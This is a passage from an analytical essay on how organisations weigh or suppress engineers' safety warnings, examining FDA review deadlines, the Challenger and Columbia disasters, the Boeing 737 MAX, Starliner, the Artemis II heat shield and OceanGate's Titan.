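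The FDA responded that it could not replicate these numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at the agency's drug centre, added that the FDA approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. Carpenter then corrected the data. He admitted omitting four or five black-box warnings but said the FDA's own records had also missed many. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, in the corrected data for 1993 to 2005, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline had severe problems, compared with 5% of 226 others.

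The percentages amount to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a few errors could matter. If three of the 13 did not belong there and the second group had three more problems than Carpenter counted, the rates would be 11% and 6%, and chance alone could plausibly explain the difference. The two sides also seem to have disagreed about which drugs were near a deadline. Only 28% of the drugs in Carpenter's revised figures were near one, which is hard to reconcile with Throckmorton's "vast majority".

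In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2011), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues examined a longer period and first checked whether deadlines changed when the FDA approved drugs. Using 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008, they calculated how likely the agency was, in each month of a review, to approve a drug that was still waiting.

For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth, and the rate fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth. Before the deadlines existed, approval was less likely in the sixth month than in either the fourth or the eighth. For standard drugs, approvals in the tenth month rose sharply after the deadline moved from the twelfth month to the tenth, although the rate in the tenth month was not significantly higher than in the two months after it. This is strong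 evidence that the FDA timed approvals to meet its deadlines.

The researchers then compared later safety problems among drugs approved from 1993 to 2007. They counted a drug as approved near the deadline if the FDA approved it in the month of the deadline or the month before. They adjusted for the disease the drug treated, the year of submission, priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the company's experience with approvals.

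| Later event | Odds for drugs approved near a deadline, relative to others |
|---|---|
| New black-box warning | 3.27 times |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 times |
| Discontinued dosage form | 1.54 times (not significant) |

Drugs approved near a deadline also had significantly more safety alerts. An odds ratio of 3.27 would raise a risk of 5% to just under 15%, which is close to the difference in the revised 2008 figures. The ratio for withdrawals is probably less precise, since few drugs leave the market for safety reasons.

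Difficult drugs may simply take longer to review, in which case the deadline would not have caused their problems. To test this, Carpenter and colleagues also compared drugs approved just before a deadline with drugs that had reached the same stage of review before deadlines existed. They report that the result supports their main finding, which makes this explanation less likely, though the FDA may also have changed how readily it issued warnings over those decades.

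In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argue that the analysis left out obvious confounding variables and used data with several clear errors. After correcting the data and adding the variables, they found that the link between deadlines and later safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant.

Clark Nardinelli was an FDA economist and had signed a letter to the journal about the 2008 study, so this criticism comes partly from the agency whose decisions are in question. Carpenter also had a published conclusion to defend. Rerunning the analysis would be better than discounting either side for its stake, because both teams arranged to make their data public. On the published evidence, the rush of approvals before deadlines is well established, while its effect on safety is plausible but unsettled.

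### Time pressure and late objections

Deadlines could lead to less safe approvals even if FDA managers did not discount adverse findings for arriving late. Reviewers with less time may find fewer faults. Carpenter and colleagues, using data from the FDA's advisory committees of outside experts, suggest that deadlines may also cut short the last stage of a review, when the agency settles a drug's label and its plans for managing risks. The FDA could then accept that a drug has a dangerous side effect and still fail to warn doctors about it clearly enough.

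The sample also includes only drugs that the FDA approved. If a reviewer raises a serious objection two weeks before the deadline and the agency rejects the application, the late finding has had its full effect, but the drug appears in the data only if the agency approves it later. The researchers left out rejected drugs partly because the FDA did not consistently release information about them and partly because the agency faces different incentives when it rejects a drug. Rejecting one shortly before a deadline often just returns the work to the company, with much less risk to the agency's reputation.

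A direct test would need the date of each reviewer's objection, the response to it and the drug's later safety record. Researchers could then check whether equally serious objections were less likely to change the decision when they came in the final weeks. If so, they would still have to work out whether officials disbelieved the late objections or wanted to avoid the cost of delay, which was high for the FDA. KFF Health News reported in 2008 that company fees covered about half of the $680 million the agency would spend on reviewing new drugs that year, and the agency stood to lose some of that money if it missed too many deadlines.

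Carpenter and colleagues also acknowledge that deadlines may do more good than harm, because they bring new treatments to patients sooner. The comparison is between a higher rate of later warnings and the number of people whom effective drugs helped during the months that the deadlines saved.

### What acceptance rates can show

Agencies can decline recommendations from public auditors, accident investigators and expert committees, but the share they accept can be a misleading measure of discounting. In the pump example, a company with perfect judgement would accept only the correct alarms, which are 47% of the careful evaluator's and 14% of the habitual alarmist's. It would seem to favour the evaluator by more than three to one, even though it had judged every alarm on its content.

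If the company accepted the same share of alarms from both reporters, it could appear to treat them alike while rejecting most of the evaluator's correct warnings. At a rate of 14%, it would accept about 24 of her 170 alarms, and so reject at least 56 of the 80 that were correct.

Acceptance rates also depend on which findings people choose to submit. Welch and Penman report that when a company calls its hotline a "help line", it receives more reports and substantiates a smaller share of them. That share can fall even if managers listen as well as they did before. Similarly, an auditor who recommends only what an agency already plans to do can have a very high acceptance rate, and an agency can keep its rate high by adopting the cheap recommendations and declining the expensive ones.

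The same caution applies to formal dissents. If managers uphold few of them, they may be dismissing good objections, or staff may be using the procedure mainly for disputes that reasonable engineers could decide either way. If an agency resolves its clearest faults informally, few of the cases that reach a formal appeal will succeed.

Following up rejected findings would provide better evidence. If contractors' rejected warnings later proved correct much more often than employees' did, managers had probably demanded stronger proof from contractors. The comparison would not be conclusive, because the two groups might report different kinds of fault, but it would show how often rejected warnings were correct, which an acceptance rate does not. Somebody would also have to keep testing products after the organisation had decided that nothing was wrong with them.

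### What surveys can add

Records of reports leave out people who saw a problem and didn't report it. Welch and Penman show an example in which one business unit made 0.5 reports per 100 employees and the corporate centre made 6.1. They regard frequent reporting as a sign of a healthy organisation, but readers cannot tell from the figures alone whether the business unit had few problems or its staff were afraid to report them. Researchers can use a confidential survey to ask people directly whether they saw a fault and decided not to report it.

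A survey's weakness is that people choose whether to answer. Suppose the pump company sends a questionnaire to 1,000 engineers, 200 reply, and 80 of them (40%) say a manager pressed them to soften a finding. The true share among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 8%, if none of the other 800 had been pressed, to 88%, if all of them had. If 800 had replied and 40% of them had reported pressure, the range would narrow to between 32% and 52%.

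The survey's error could run in either direction. Engineers with a grievance have more reason to fill in the questionnaire, while those who fear their managers may doubt that it is confidential and not respond. The number of complaints can still be useful as a minimum. Even if every engineer who ignored the survey was content, 80 complaints of pressure would justify an investigation.

Survey answers also reflect perceptions. A manager who asks for a second test may think he is being careful, while the engineer thinks he is stalling. An engineer may believe that managers ignored her finding because she was junior, but she seldom knows what they said in the meeting or what other evidence they had. Managers' own accounts are no more reliable. The managers Stubben and colleagues studied said they preferred first-hand reports but treated second-hand ones as more credible, and most of the economists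 in the experiment on authors' names said that only content should count.

Answers about particular events are easier to check than answers about pressure in general. The pump company could ask whether, in the past year, anyone had told an engineer to remove a test result from a report, and compare the drafts with the final versions.

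## Accidents and near misses in which engineers were overruled

After a major accident, investigators can question everyone involved and compare the answers with charts, faxes and memos written beforehand. Their reports often include the objection, the reply and the reasons people gave, which hotline records and surveys lack. Investigators choose these cases because something went wrong, so most are subject to hindsight selection and outcome bias. The dispute over the heat shield of NASA's Artemis II spacecraft is an exception, because both sides stated their positions before the flight.

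### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its two booster rockets, and hot gas had escaped through it. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching in the cold. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traces that advice hour by hour.

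NASA raised the question first, at about 1 p.m. on 27 January, when a manager from Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, asked a Thiokol manager whether the forecast worried the company. Thiokol's engineers in Utah met that afternoon and decided that it did. Cold rubber is harder and moves into place more slowly, so gas might get past the first O-ring before it sealed. On the coldest previous launch, with the O-rings at about 53°F (12°C), soot had blown past a seal. The forecast for the next morning's launch was 26°F (−3°C).

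In the first telephone conference, at 5:45 p.m., Marshall manager Judson Lovingood thought Thiokol was recommending a delay, and he advised telling Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme. Lovingood's superior at Marshall, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol was only raising questions. Reinartz later confirmed that he had decided not to take the matter to Aldrich.

The second conference began at 8:45 p.m. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, explained why cold would slow them down. When someone asked him to quantify the danger, he said he didn't have the data to do so. Another participant pointed out that soot had got past a seal even on a flight launched at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that a flight launched in the cold had leaked much more. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, then recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F.

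Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, answered that the data did not change the accepted case for flying. By his own account, he also objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule "on the eve of launch", after 24 successful flights, and that the rule might keep NASA from launching until April. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by Thiokol's reasoning but would not launch against its recommendation.

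Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson repeated their objections until they felt nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior executive present, said the company had to make a management decision, and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers then agreed to recommend the launch. They had one technical argument that had not come across clearly before: O-rings had still sealed in tests after engineers cut large pieces out of them.

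At about 11 p.m. Thiokol announced its new recommendation. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Thiokol's representative at the launch site, Allan McDonald, kept arguing for a delay and was told that his concerns would go forward as advice. Soon afterwards Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich about rough seas that might stop ships from recovering the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. Aldrich, his superior and the launch director did not know of Thiokol's objection when Challenger launched at 11:38 the next morning.

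### Why the objection failed

NASA officials gave a reason based on the content of the engineers' assessment, saying that the data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. The criticism was fair, since Boisjoly relied heavily on a comparison between two flights and could not say how much the cold increased the risk.

However, the managers did not hold the reassuring data to the same standard. Mulloy cited two tests in which an O-ring had sealed at 30°F, but these used a laboratory device, not a real booster joint. The coldest test he knew of that included the joint's putty as well as its O-ring was at 40°F, well above the forecast. Thiokol finally concluded that the data were inconclusive and recommended that NASA launch. Boisjoly and Lund both testified that they normally had to show that the boosters were ready to fly, but that night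 they had to prove that the boosters would fail. This reversal of the burden of proof meant that inconclusive data favoured launching.

Timing also affected the outcome, at least by Mulloy's account. He was entitled to consider the consequences of waiting until April. But Thiokol's first suggestion that afternoon had been to launch at noon or later on the scheduled day, which would have been far less disruptive than a permanent rule. The warning came late partly because the forecast did, although Boisjoly said he had been trying since October to get data on how cold affected the rubber.

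The source of the warning had mixed effects. Marshall gave Thiokol's official position great weight, since Hardy would not go against it. But Mulloy took his recommendations from one Thiokol manager, Joseph Kilminster, and once Kilminster changed his answer, the engineers had no official way to convey their opposition to NASA. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer". Mason denied that Marshall's remarks had much influenced him, so the motive is the Commission's inference, though the sequence of events supports it.

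Aldrich never received the finding, so he did not discount it. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that the people in charge would have launched if they had known all the facts, and the launch director said the same, though both were judging after the accident. William Lucas, Marshall's director, had heard before the launch that some Thiokol staff had at first opposed it, and had not pursued the matter. He testified that he would have thought differently if he had known what he learned at the hearings.

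A second dispute that morning offers a rough check on this claim. Rockwell International, which built the shuttle's orbiter, worried that ice on the launch pad might strike the vehicle. This concern did reach Aldrich. At a 9 a.m. meeting, Rockwell's representative told him that the company could not assure NASA that it was safe to fly. NASA's engineers had calculated that the falling ice would miss the orbiter even in stronger winds, and Aldrich went ahead with the launch after all three NASA managers he consulted recommended it.

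Aldrich might therefore have gone ahead even if he had heard about the O-rings. But Thiokol's warning was clearer than Rockwell's. Thiokol's initial advice against launching was in writing, whereas Rockwell's representatives never said "no-go" and the Commission found their position ambiguous. The Commission still called the decision to launch despite the ice questionable, because NASA again seemed to want proof of danger instead of proof of safety. It reached this verdict even though the ice played no part in the accident, so at least on this point it did not judge the decision by the outcome.

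### Vaughan's account of Challenger

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the accident because she thought it was a case of organisational misconduct, but NASA's own documents changed her mind (Vaughan, 2004, *Theorizing disaster*). The Commission had criticised Mulloy for repeatedly waiving a "launch constraint" on the boosters. Vaughan found that a constraint required an extra review before launch rather than prohibiting flight, and that a waiver was a signed record that the review had taken place.

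She also found that the Commission had misread some of the engineers' early warnings. In a 1977 memo, the NASA engineer Leon Ray wrote that making no change to the joint was unacceptable and listed designs that would solve the problem, but the Commission reported that he had called the joint's design unacceptable. The word "catastrophe" in Boisjoly's 1985 warning was an official category for the consequences of a failure, and it applied to more than 700 shuttle parts.

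Vaughan found that managers and engineers had accepted the O-ring damage together. When O-rings came back damaged from a flight, they treated the damage as a possible danger, analysed it and decided the risk was acceptable. The next successful flight became a precedent for accepting more damage. Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had themselves written the earlier risk assessments.

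She gives two reasons why nobody stopped the process. Budget cuts and a crowded schedule had made compromises between cost and safety routine for engineers as well as managers. NASA's reviews also filtered out doubt as information moved upwards. The lowest-level reviews were day-long arguments over thick packets of charts, while the top review covered two pages in ten minutes.

Columbia Magazine, describing Vaughan's work, reports that the engineers did not have enough data to persuade NASA's managers that the Challenger launch was unsafe. If that is right, and NASA would have demanded the same data from anyone, the engineers were overruled because of the content of their warning, not its source.

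This is hard to reconcile with the testimony of Boisjoly and Lund, who said that the standard of proof that night was the opposite of normal. The two accounts could both be right if NASA had two normal standards. A contractor had to show that its hardware was ready, but anyone who wanted to reopen a risk NASA had already accepted had to bring new data. Thiokol's engineers may have thought the first standard applied, and Mulloy the second. His complaint about a new launch rule fits this reading, though neither Vaughan nor the Commission explains it this way.

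If this reading is right, the warning's lateness counted against it, even though nobody claimed that late warnings are less reliable. Each successful flight with damaged O-rings made the next objection harder to sustain, so the same argument would have needed less proof after the first such flight than after years of them.

Vaughan's evidence is strongest on the years before the Challenger accident. She attributes the spread of false confidence to NASA's structure, not to managers hiding information. But structure explains less about the night before the launch, when Lovingood suggested telling Aldrich about the engineers' concerns and Reinartz decided against it. Mulloy testified that the O-rings were a matter for his level of management and that the participants had resolved it. Aldrich testified that the programme's rules required managers to report critical problems to him.

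### What the temperature data supported

Boisjoly compared a cold flight that leaked with a warm flight that also leaked. This comparison leaves out the flights that did not leak. If nearly all of those were warm, one leak at 75°F is weak evidence against the idea that cold is dangerous.

A teaching sheet from the University of Waterloo uses the teleconference as an example of judging a trend from only part of the data. It reprints the introduction to a 1989 paper by the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, who analysed all 23 earlier launches with data. They found strong evidence that O-ring damage was more likely in the cold. They estimated that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F, the temperature at launch, and at least 2% at 60°F.

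On these figures, waiting for warmer weather would have lowered the chance of disaster by roughly 11 percentage points. A manager who believed the figures could justify launching only if a delay was at least 11% as bad as losing the shuttle and its crew, and a delay of a few hours or days was clearly not that bad.

The estimate for 31°F is uncertain because it extends the trend 22 degrees below the coldest earlier launch. Analysts who look for a pattern after an accident can also find one by chance, but that is less of a concern here because Thiokol's engineers had singled out temperature before the launch.

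The reanalysis shows failings on both sides. The engineers had better evidence than they managed to present in an evening, so the managers were right that the argument they heard was weak. But the managers also had access to the flight records, and any of them could have asked about the flights without damage, which would have required no new tests.

### Requests for pictures of Columbia's wing

When the shuttle Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers at Marshall noticed the strike on film the next morning, according to Spaceflight Now's *Decision-making during the flight*. Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February, killing its seven astronauts.

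The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recounts in *Decision Making at NASA* that the shuttle's designers were once extremely concerned about foam strikes, because pressing a thumbnail into parts of the orbiter's heat protection could leave a mark. But foam kept coming off in flight, in pieces as large as a briefcase. This looks like another case of normalisation of deviance, although the board did not reach its view independently of Vaughan. She joined its staff and wrote a chapter of its report, as she explains in *NASA Revisited*.

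Engineers struggled to get anyone to look at Columbia's wing. Four days into the flight, Rodney Rocha, a chief engineer at Johnson Space Center, emailed to ask whether the crew had been told to inspect it, but he got no answer. According to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*, the board counted this email among eight missed opportunities during the flight.

Linda Ham, who led the mission management team, had heard that somebody wanted pictures. By her account, reported in The New York Times (2003), she spent much of 22 January trying to find out who. She asked in the room where Rocha and other engineers were working, and learned nothing. Rocha later said he regretted not speaking up at her team's meeting. In Spaceflight Now's *Ham overcome by emotion when describing anguish* (2003), Ham said she had never received a formal request for satellite pictures and had accepted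 a hurried analysis led by Boeing.

NASA could easily have obtained pictures. According to Furniss, the board's chairman, Hal Gehman, testified that bureaucracy had prevented NASA from accepting an offer of pictures from the National Imagery and Mapping Agency, a US intelligence agency. A NASA witness said in testimony published by SpaceRef that NASA would have had to describe the matter as urgent and had "no basis" for doing so. This reasoning was circular, because pictures were the obvious way to find out whether the damage was urgent.

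The channel through which the request came probably mattered more here than in any other case in this section. Ham said she looked for the person making the request and dropped the matter when she could not find anyone. She could instead have asked whether the wing needed a closer look, which did not depend on who had made the request. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board similarly criticised managers and engineers for deferring to "layered and cumbersome regulations" instead of the fundamentals of safety.

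A formal request might still have failed, since Ham accepted the Boeing-led analysis. She was also defending her own decisions when she gave her account after the disaster. Rocha's silence at the meeting is closer to the mum effect than to discounting.

The shuttle was already in orbit, so taking pictures would have caused little disruption and would not have meant cancelling a launch. Furniss reported that nobody knew whether pictures would have changed the outcome. They would have been of little use if NASA could neither have repaired the wing nor rescued the crew, but that was not why NASA declined them.

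### The FAA's specialists and Boeing

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people and led to a congressional investigation. In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the House Transportation Committee found that several career officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aircraft manufacturers, had documented cases where managers overruled the agency's technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* quotes this finding.

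This describes a different kind of source effect from the one at Thiokol. The managers may have respected their specialists but given Boeing's arguments more weight than they deserved. An investigator would test this by asking whether the managers would have accepted the same argument from a smaller, less influential manufacturer.

The finding does not by itself show that the specialists were right. A company that disagrees with an FAA engineer may reasonably appeal to the engineer's manager, and some of those appeals should succeed. If the officials who documented the cases had lost those disputes, they also had a stake in how the cases were presented. The committee said that a draft FAA employee survey gave results consistent with the finding, but a survey mainly records what employees believed about their managers' reasons. The committee's majority staff wrote the report, so it gives one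 party's view.

The fault behind the crashes involved MCAS, flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a faulty sensor. According to Business Jet Traveler, the committee found that a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA had raised concerns inside the company in 2016 about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, but had not passed them on to the agency. This was therefore not a case of FAA managers overruling their own experts' warnings about the fault.

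### Starliner

Boeing's Starliner capsule took two astronauts to the International Space Station in June 2024 on a test flight planned to last about one to two weeks. Its propulsion system malfunctioned and it lost some of its ability to manoeuvre. NASA eventually brought the capsule back empty, and the astronauts stayed in space for about nine months.

NASA's report on the Starliner incident, published in February 2026, blamed the agency's leadership and culture as well as the hardware, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026). Republic World's *'Technical Difficulties Apparent'* (2026) says the investigators described breakdowns in communication and unprofessional conduct when people disagreed.

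Such conduct can stop people from raising objections and make managers less likely to listen to them. But it does not show that managers set aside any particular warning because of who gave it. Managers can decide on the evidence after a rude meeting, and they can ignore a junior engineer even when everyone is polite. To show discounting of this kind, an investigator would need to match individual objections with the answers they received.

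An organisation that criticises itself is usually more believable than one that praises itself, for the same reason that the insider's alarms were so reliable in the pump example. That reason applies only partly to NASA's report on the Starliner crewed flight test. Space & Defense's *NASA Releases Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation* says that the team finished its work in November 2025. Jared Isaacman, who released the report as NASA's administrator, took office only in December, so he had less to lose by admitting mistakes from 2024 than the people who made them would have had.

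Bloomberg Government's *Boeing Starliner Mishap Labeled One of Worst NASA Disasters* (2026) reports that NASA classed the Starliner flight as a "Type A" mishap, the category it had used for Challenger and Columbia. The Starliner astronauts survived, but NASA did not treat that as proof that the flight had gone acceptably.

### The Artemis II heat shield

NASA flew its Orion capsule around the Moon without a crew in 2022, on the Artemis I mission. The heat shield came back with chunks missing. According to The Silicon Graybeard (2026), the public first saw photographs of the damage almost a year and a half later, in an inspector general's report. NASA planned to use a nearly identical shield on Artemis II, which would carry astronauts.

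NASA concluded that the outer material of the Artemis capsule's heat shield was not porous enough to let hot gas escape, so pressure built up and cracked it, as Moon Monday explains. The agency kept the material but changed the capsule's planned path through the atmosphere so that less heat would build up. Investigating the damage had already delayed the mission, and The Space Review's *Artemis reentry* lists the heat shield among the reasons NASA moved the launch from late 2024 to September 2025.

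Charles Camarda, a former astronaut who had spent two decades at NASA as a research scientist, thought this was not enough. He told AccuWeather that he had spent months trying to get NASA's leaders to listen. Danny Olivas, another former astronaut, had served on the independent team that reviewed the problem for NASA and also expressed concerns.

On 8 January 2026 Isaacman brought both men to NASA headquarters for a meeting of more than three hours with the engineers who had investigated the shield. According to a reporter's account quoted in Behind the Black's *Isaacman okays flying Artemis-2 manned, despite heat shield questions*, Isaacman said at the start that he accepted the decision to fly, and hoped that access to the experts would ease the critics' concerns. Camarda writes in *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* that he had expected a technical discussion, but was told at the start that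 the decision was final and that he could not present his case.

The two accounts agree that NASA had decided before it heard the critics that day. NASA could use the meeting to explain its decision, but the critics were unlikely to change it. However, NASA did not ignore the warning on the grounds that it came from outsiders. The agency had accepted that the damage was real, commissioned an independent review, delayed the mission and altered the re-entry. Its engineers had also analysed what would happen if large chunks of the shield came away entirely. Camarda's position as an outsider may have affected the hearing he got, but it is much less clear that it affected the decision to fly.

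The two critics also reached different conclusions. Camarda remained opposed. Olivas told KEYT in January that this was a "deviant heat shield" and not one that NASA would want to give its astronauts, but the station counted him among those who believed the mission was safe. Their disagreement suggests that a well-informed person could reasonably have taken either position.

Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026. A safe return is weak evidence that the decision to fly was right, because the critics expected one too. Before the capsule came back, Scientific American quoted a critic named Pope who thought the mission would probably succeed but put the risk of a heat shield failure between one in five and one in 50.

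Suppose an observer starts out thinking that these two figures are equally likely. The crew would return safely 80% of the time if the risk was one in five, and 98% of the time if it was one in 50. One safe return should therefore raise the observer's estimate of the chance that the lower figure is correct from 50% to only 55%. Raising it to 95% would take 15 safe returns under the same conditions. A single success is thus weak evidence against a risk of one in five, which most people would find intolerable.

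The condition of Artemis II's recovered heat shield is better evidence about NASA's explanation for the damage on Artemis I in 2022 than the crew's survival is. In National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test*, Orion's programme manager, Howard Hu, predicted that the shield might lose some charred material, but less than on Artemis I. Light damage would support NASA's explanation, while heavy damage would count against it even if the crew were unharmed. O-ring damage on the flights before Challenger should likewise have counted as evidence of a problem, even though those crews returned safely.

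A safe outcome does not show that managers were wrong to accept a warning. For example, NASA kept its astronauts off the Starliner capsule, which then landed safely without them.

### What case reports can establish

The Challenger record shows that Thiokol's managers changed their recommendation after Marshall criticised it, and that Marshall's managers then telephoned Aldrich without mentioning the original recommendation. This sequence separates the engineers' failure to persuade from the managers' failure to pass the warning on.

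A case study can also show how a warning was lost. No survey would have revealed that Ham was trying to find out who had made a request while Rocha was working in the room where she asked. Other organisations can then look for specific problems of this kind, such as a rule that a safety question needs a formal sponsor before anyone will consider it.

Investigators can record the reasons people gave, but establishing their actual reasons is harder. Lovingood and Reinartz disagreed about whether Thiokol had recommended a delay in the first call. McDonald argued late into the night against launching, yet Mulloy and Hardy both remembered that, just before Thiokol's private discussion, he made a point they took as support for the launch. All five were describing events only weeks old, and the accident had given each of them a reason to remember selectively.

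Case reports are selected in hindsight, so they cannot establish how often organisations wrongly dismiss engineers' warnings. Vaughan noticed that the Challenger commission had studied the engineering charts only for the boosters, where the words "acceptable risk" alarmed the commissioners. The same words appeared in the charts for other shuttle components throughout the programme because, according to a NASA document from before the first shuttle flight, engineers had to decide before each launch whether the remaining risks were acceptable. Nobody could therefore have used the phrase to identify which part was about to fail.

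Three famous disasters are not enough to establish whether managers nearly always judge warnings well or dismiss most of them and are usually lucky. That would also require a record of the objections engineers raised before safe flights.

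## Engineering reports that were withheld, rewritten or kept from decision-makers

Even a complete record of engineers' objections would leave out the findings that managers suppressed, because there may be no objection when managers keep a test result to themselves or never order the test. Most of what the public knows about suppression therefore comes from inquiries that could demand a company's files and question its staff.

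### How organisations suppress a finding

The pump company's managers could stop the tester's finding at several stages. They could refuse to pay for the restart test, leave her report in draft until after the release, or refer it to specialists for further study. They could also limit who sees it, change its wording from "loses the dose record" to "shows occasional display faults", or let her contract lapse. Each method has a legitimate use and leaves different evidence.

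| What managers do | Evidence it may leave | Possible legitimate reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decline to order the test | A rejected test plan or budget request | The test costs more than it is worth |
| Leave the report in draft | A draft with no final version | The author has found an error |
| Refer it for further study | A dated referral, with a late reply or none | The method is unfinished |
| Restrict who sees it | A short distribution list | The report contains trade secrets or security weaknesses |
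| Soften the wording | Differences between drafts | The first draft overstated the result |
| Remove the author | A dismissal letter, lawsuit or settlement | The author did poor work |

The best-known cases tend to involve people who lost their jobs. Dismissals usually leave the most evidence, because the person dismissed has a reason to complain and may go to court. A company that avoids ordering inconvenient tests may never be noticed, because with no results to leak, it leaves the least evidence.

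Suppressing adverse findings can also make an organisation seem more responsive to them. Suppose two companies each have 20 adverse findings. In the first, all 20 reach the release committee, which acts on ten. In the second, supervisors withhold ten and the committee acts on eight of the rest. The second committee's acceptance rate is 80%, compared with 50% at the first, although it acted on fewer findings.

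An investigator can sometimes estimate how many tests are missing by comparing two lists. Suppose a laboratory's invoices show 30 tests, staff interviews reveal 20, and 15 tests appear on both lists. The interviews revealed half of the invoiced tests. If they revealed half of all the tests, there were 40 in total, and five are on neither list. But this estimate assumes that the lists are independent. A manager who hides a test well will probably keep it off both, so the true number could be higher.

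### OceanGate

OceanGate, a company in Washington State, built a submersible called Titan to take paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic. The main part of its hull was a carbon-fibre cylinder glued to titanium ends. Titan imploded on 18 June 2023, killing all five people aboard, including the company's chief executive, Stockton Rush.

More than five years earlier, David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, had inspected the first Titan hull. His report for OceanGate (2018), dated 18 January, listed the faults he had found and what he had been unable to check. The engineering director had refused to give him the viewport's pressure-test records. He could not examine the hull's outer surface because engineers had already coated it, and he had no access that day to the oxygen system or the control computers. Pieces cut from the ends of the hull contained voids and separated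 layers. He asked for non-destructive testing, which finds internal flaws without damaging the material, before anyone dived in the vessel.

According to the US Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025), Lochridge identified 26 components that needed attention. Rush met him the next day, recorded their two-hour discussion, and fired him four days later. The dismissal letter cited an impasse over the hull.

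Lochridge complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, that OceanGate had fired him for raising safety concerns. OceanGate sued him, partly for sharing confidential information with OSHA. OSHA had a backlog and never started its investigation. It emailed a Coast Guard officer about the case, but the officer never received the message. Lochridge withdrew his complaint in December 2018, citing the emotional toll of the legal battle.

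More than 20 outside submersible professionals were also worried and signed a letter urging Rush to follow established safety practices. The US Coast Guard's *Titan Submersible* document library dates the letter to 27 March 2018. The Marine Technology Society decided that its rules did not allow it to send the letter formally, but Rush received a copy and telephoned the chairman of the society's submersibles committee to complain.

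Fortune (2023) quotes an email in which Rush complained to another critic, Rob McCallum, that established companies were using safety as an excuse to block innovation and keep new companies out of their market. This is a clear example of discounting a warning because of its source. Rush's reason was not absurd, since established operators could lose business to a newcomer, but it did not apply to Lochridge, whose salary OceanGate paid. According to the US Coast Guard, Rush said in the recorded meeting that he had hired Lochridge for his careful approach to safety but now wanted to take the opposite approach.

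LBC's *OceanGate boss claimed 'No-one is dying under my watch'* (2024) reports that Rush said in the same meeting that he had no desire to die and thought the project was one of the safest things he would ever do. He also argued that staff needed some confidence in senior management and that approving a design was not everybody's job, according to the transcript quoted in Aerossurance's *OceanGate Titan*. ABC News reports that OceanGate claimed in a later court filing that its hull-monitoring system was the best available.

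Rush piloted Titan himself, so he was probably sincere, but his sincerity is not evidence that the hull was sound. OceanGate did run one kind of test that Lochridge had recommended, lowering the empty vessel to 4,000 metres in June 2018 before anyone took it that deep.

The defence based on the monitoring system is weaker. The system recorded sounds and strain in the hull, but an engineer from the University of Washington testified to the US Coast Guard that its designers had not meant it to predict an imminent failure during a dive. Its value was in showing, between dives, whether the hull had deteriorated. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found in *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) that OceanGate had analysed these data badly.

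Events in 2019 supported the warnings about the first hull. Karl Stanley, who operated another submersible, heard sounds like gunshots on a test dive in April. On 27 May he wrote to Rush that he thought the hull had a defect that would only get worse (emails between Stanley and Rush, 2019). Two days later a Titan pilot found a crack, which turned out to be about four feet long. OceanGate's engineering director had already refused to approve dives to the Titanic, and Rush fired him soon afterwards. On 24 June the company told customers that it had cancelled the summer's expedition because its support ship had withdrawn. It did not mention the crack or report it to any authority.

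OceanGate later scrapped that hull and its replacement imploded, so the flaws Lochridge found in the first hull did not cause the disaster. But he had also warned that repeated changes in pressure could wear out an imperfect carbon hull, a warning relevant to both hulls. One of the main causes the US Coast Guard listed was OceanGate's failure to analyse how many dives the hull could survive.

Rush overruled Lochridge's report rather than suppressing it, since he received it and argued with him about it. OceanGate did suppress information later, when it hid the crack from customers. The Coast Guard also concluded that the firings discouraged other employees from raising concerns, though nobody can count the warnings this prevented. Investigators knew of 12 incident reports only because OceanGate's maintenance records listed them, and the company could not find any of the reports.

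### The tsunami estimate at Fukushima

Referring a finding for further study is often sensible, so it is harder to tell when managers do it to avoid acting. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the plant's original defences were based on a water level of 3.1 metres in 1966, and TEPCO raised this figure to between 5.4 and 5.7 metres in 2002.

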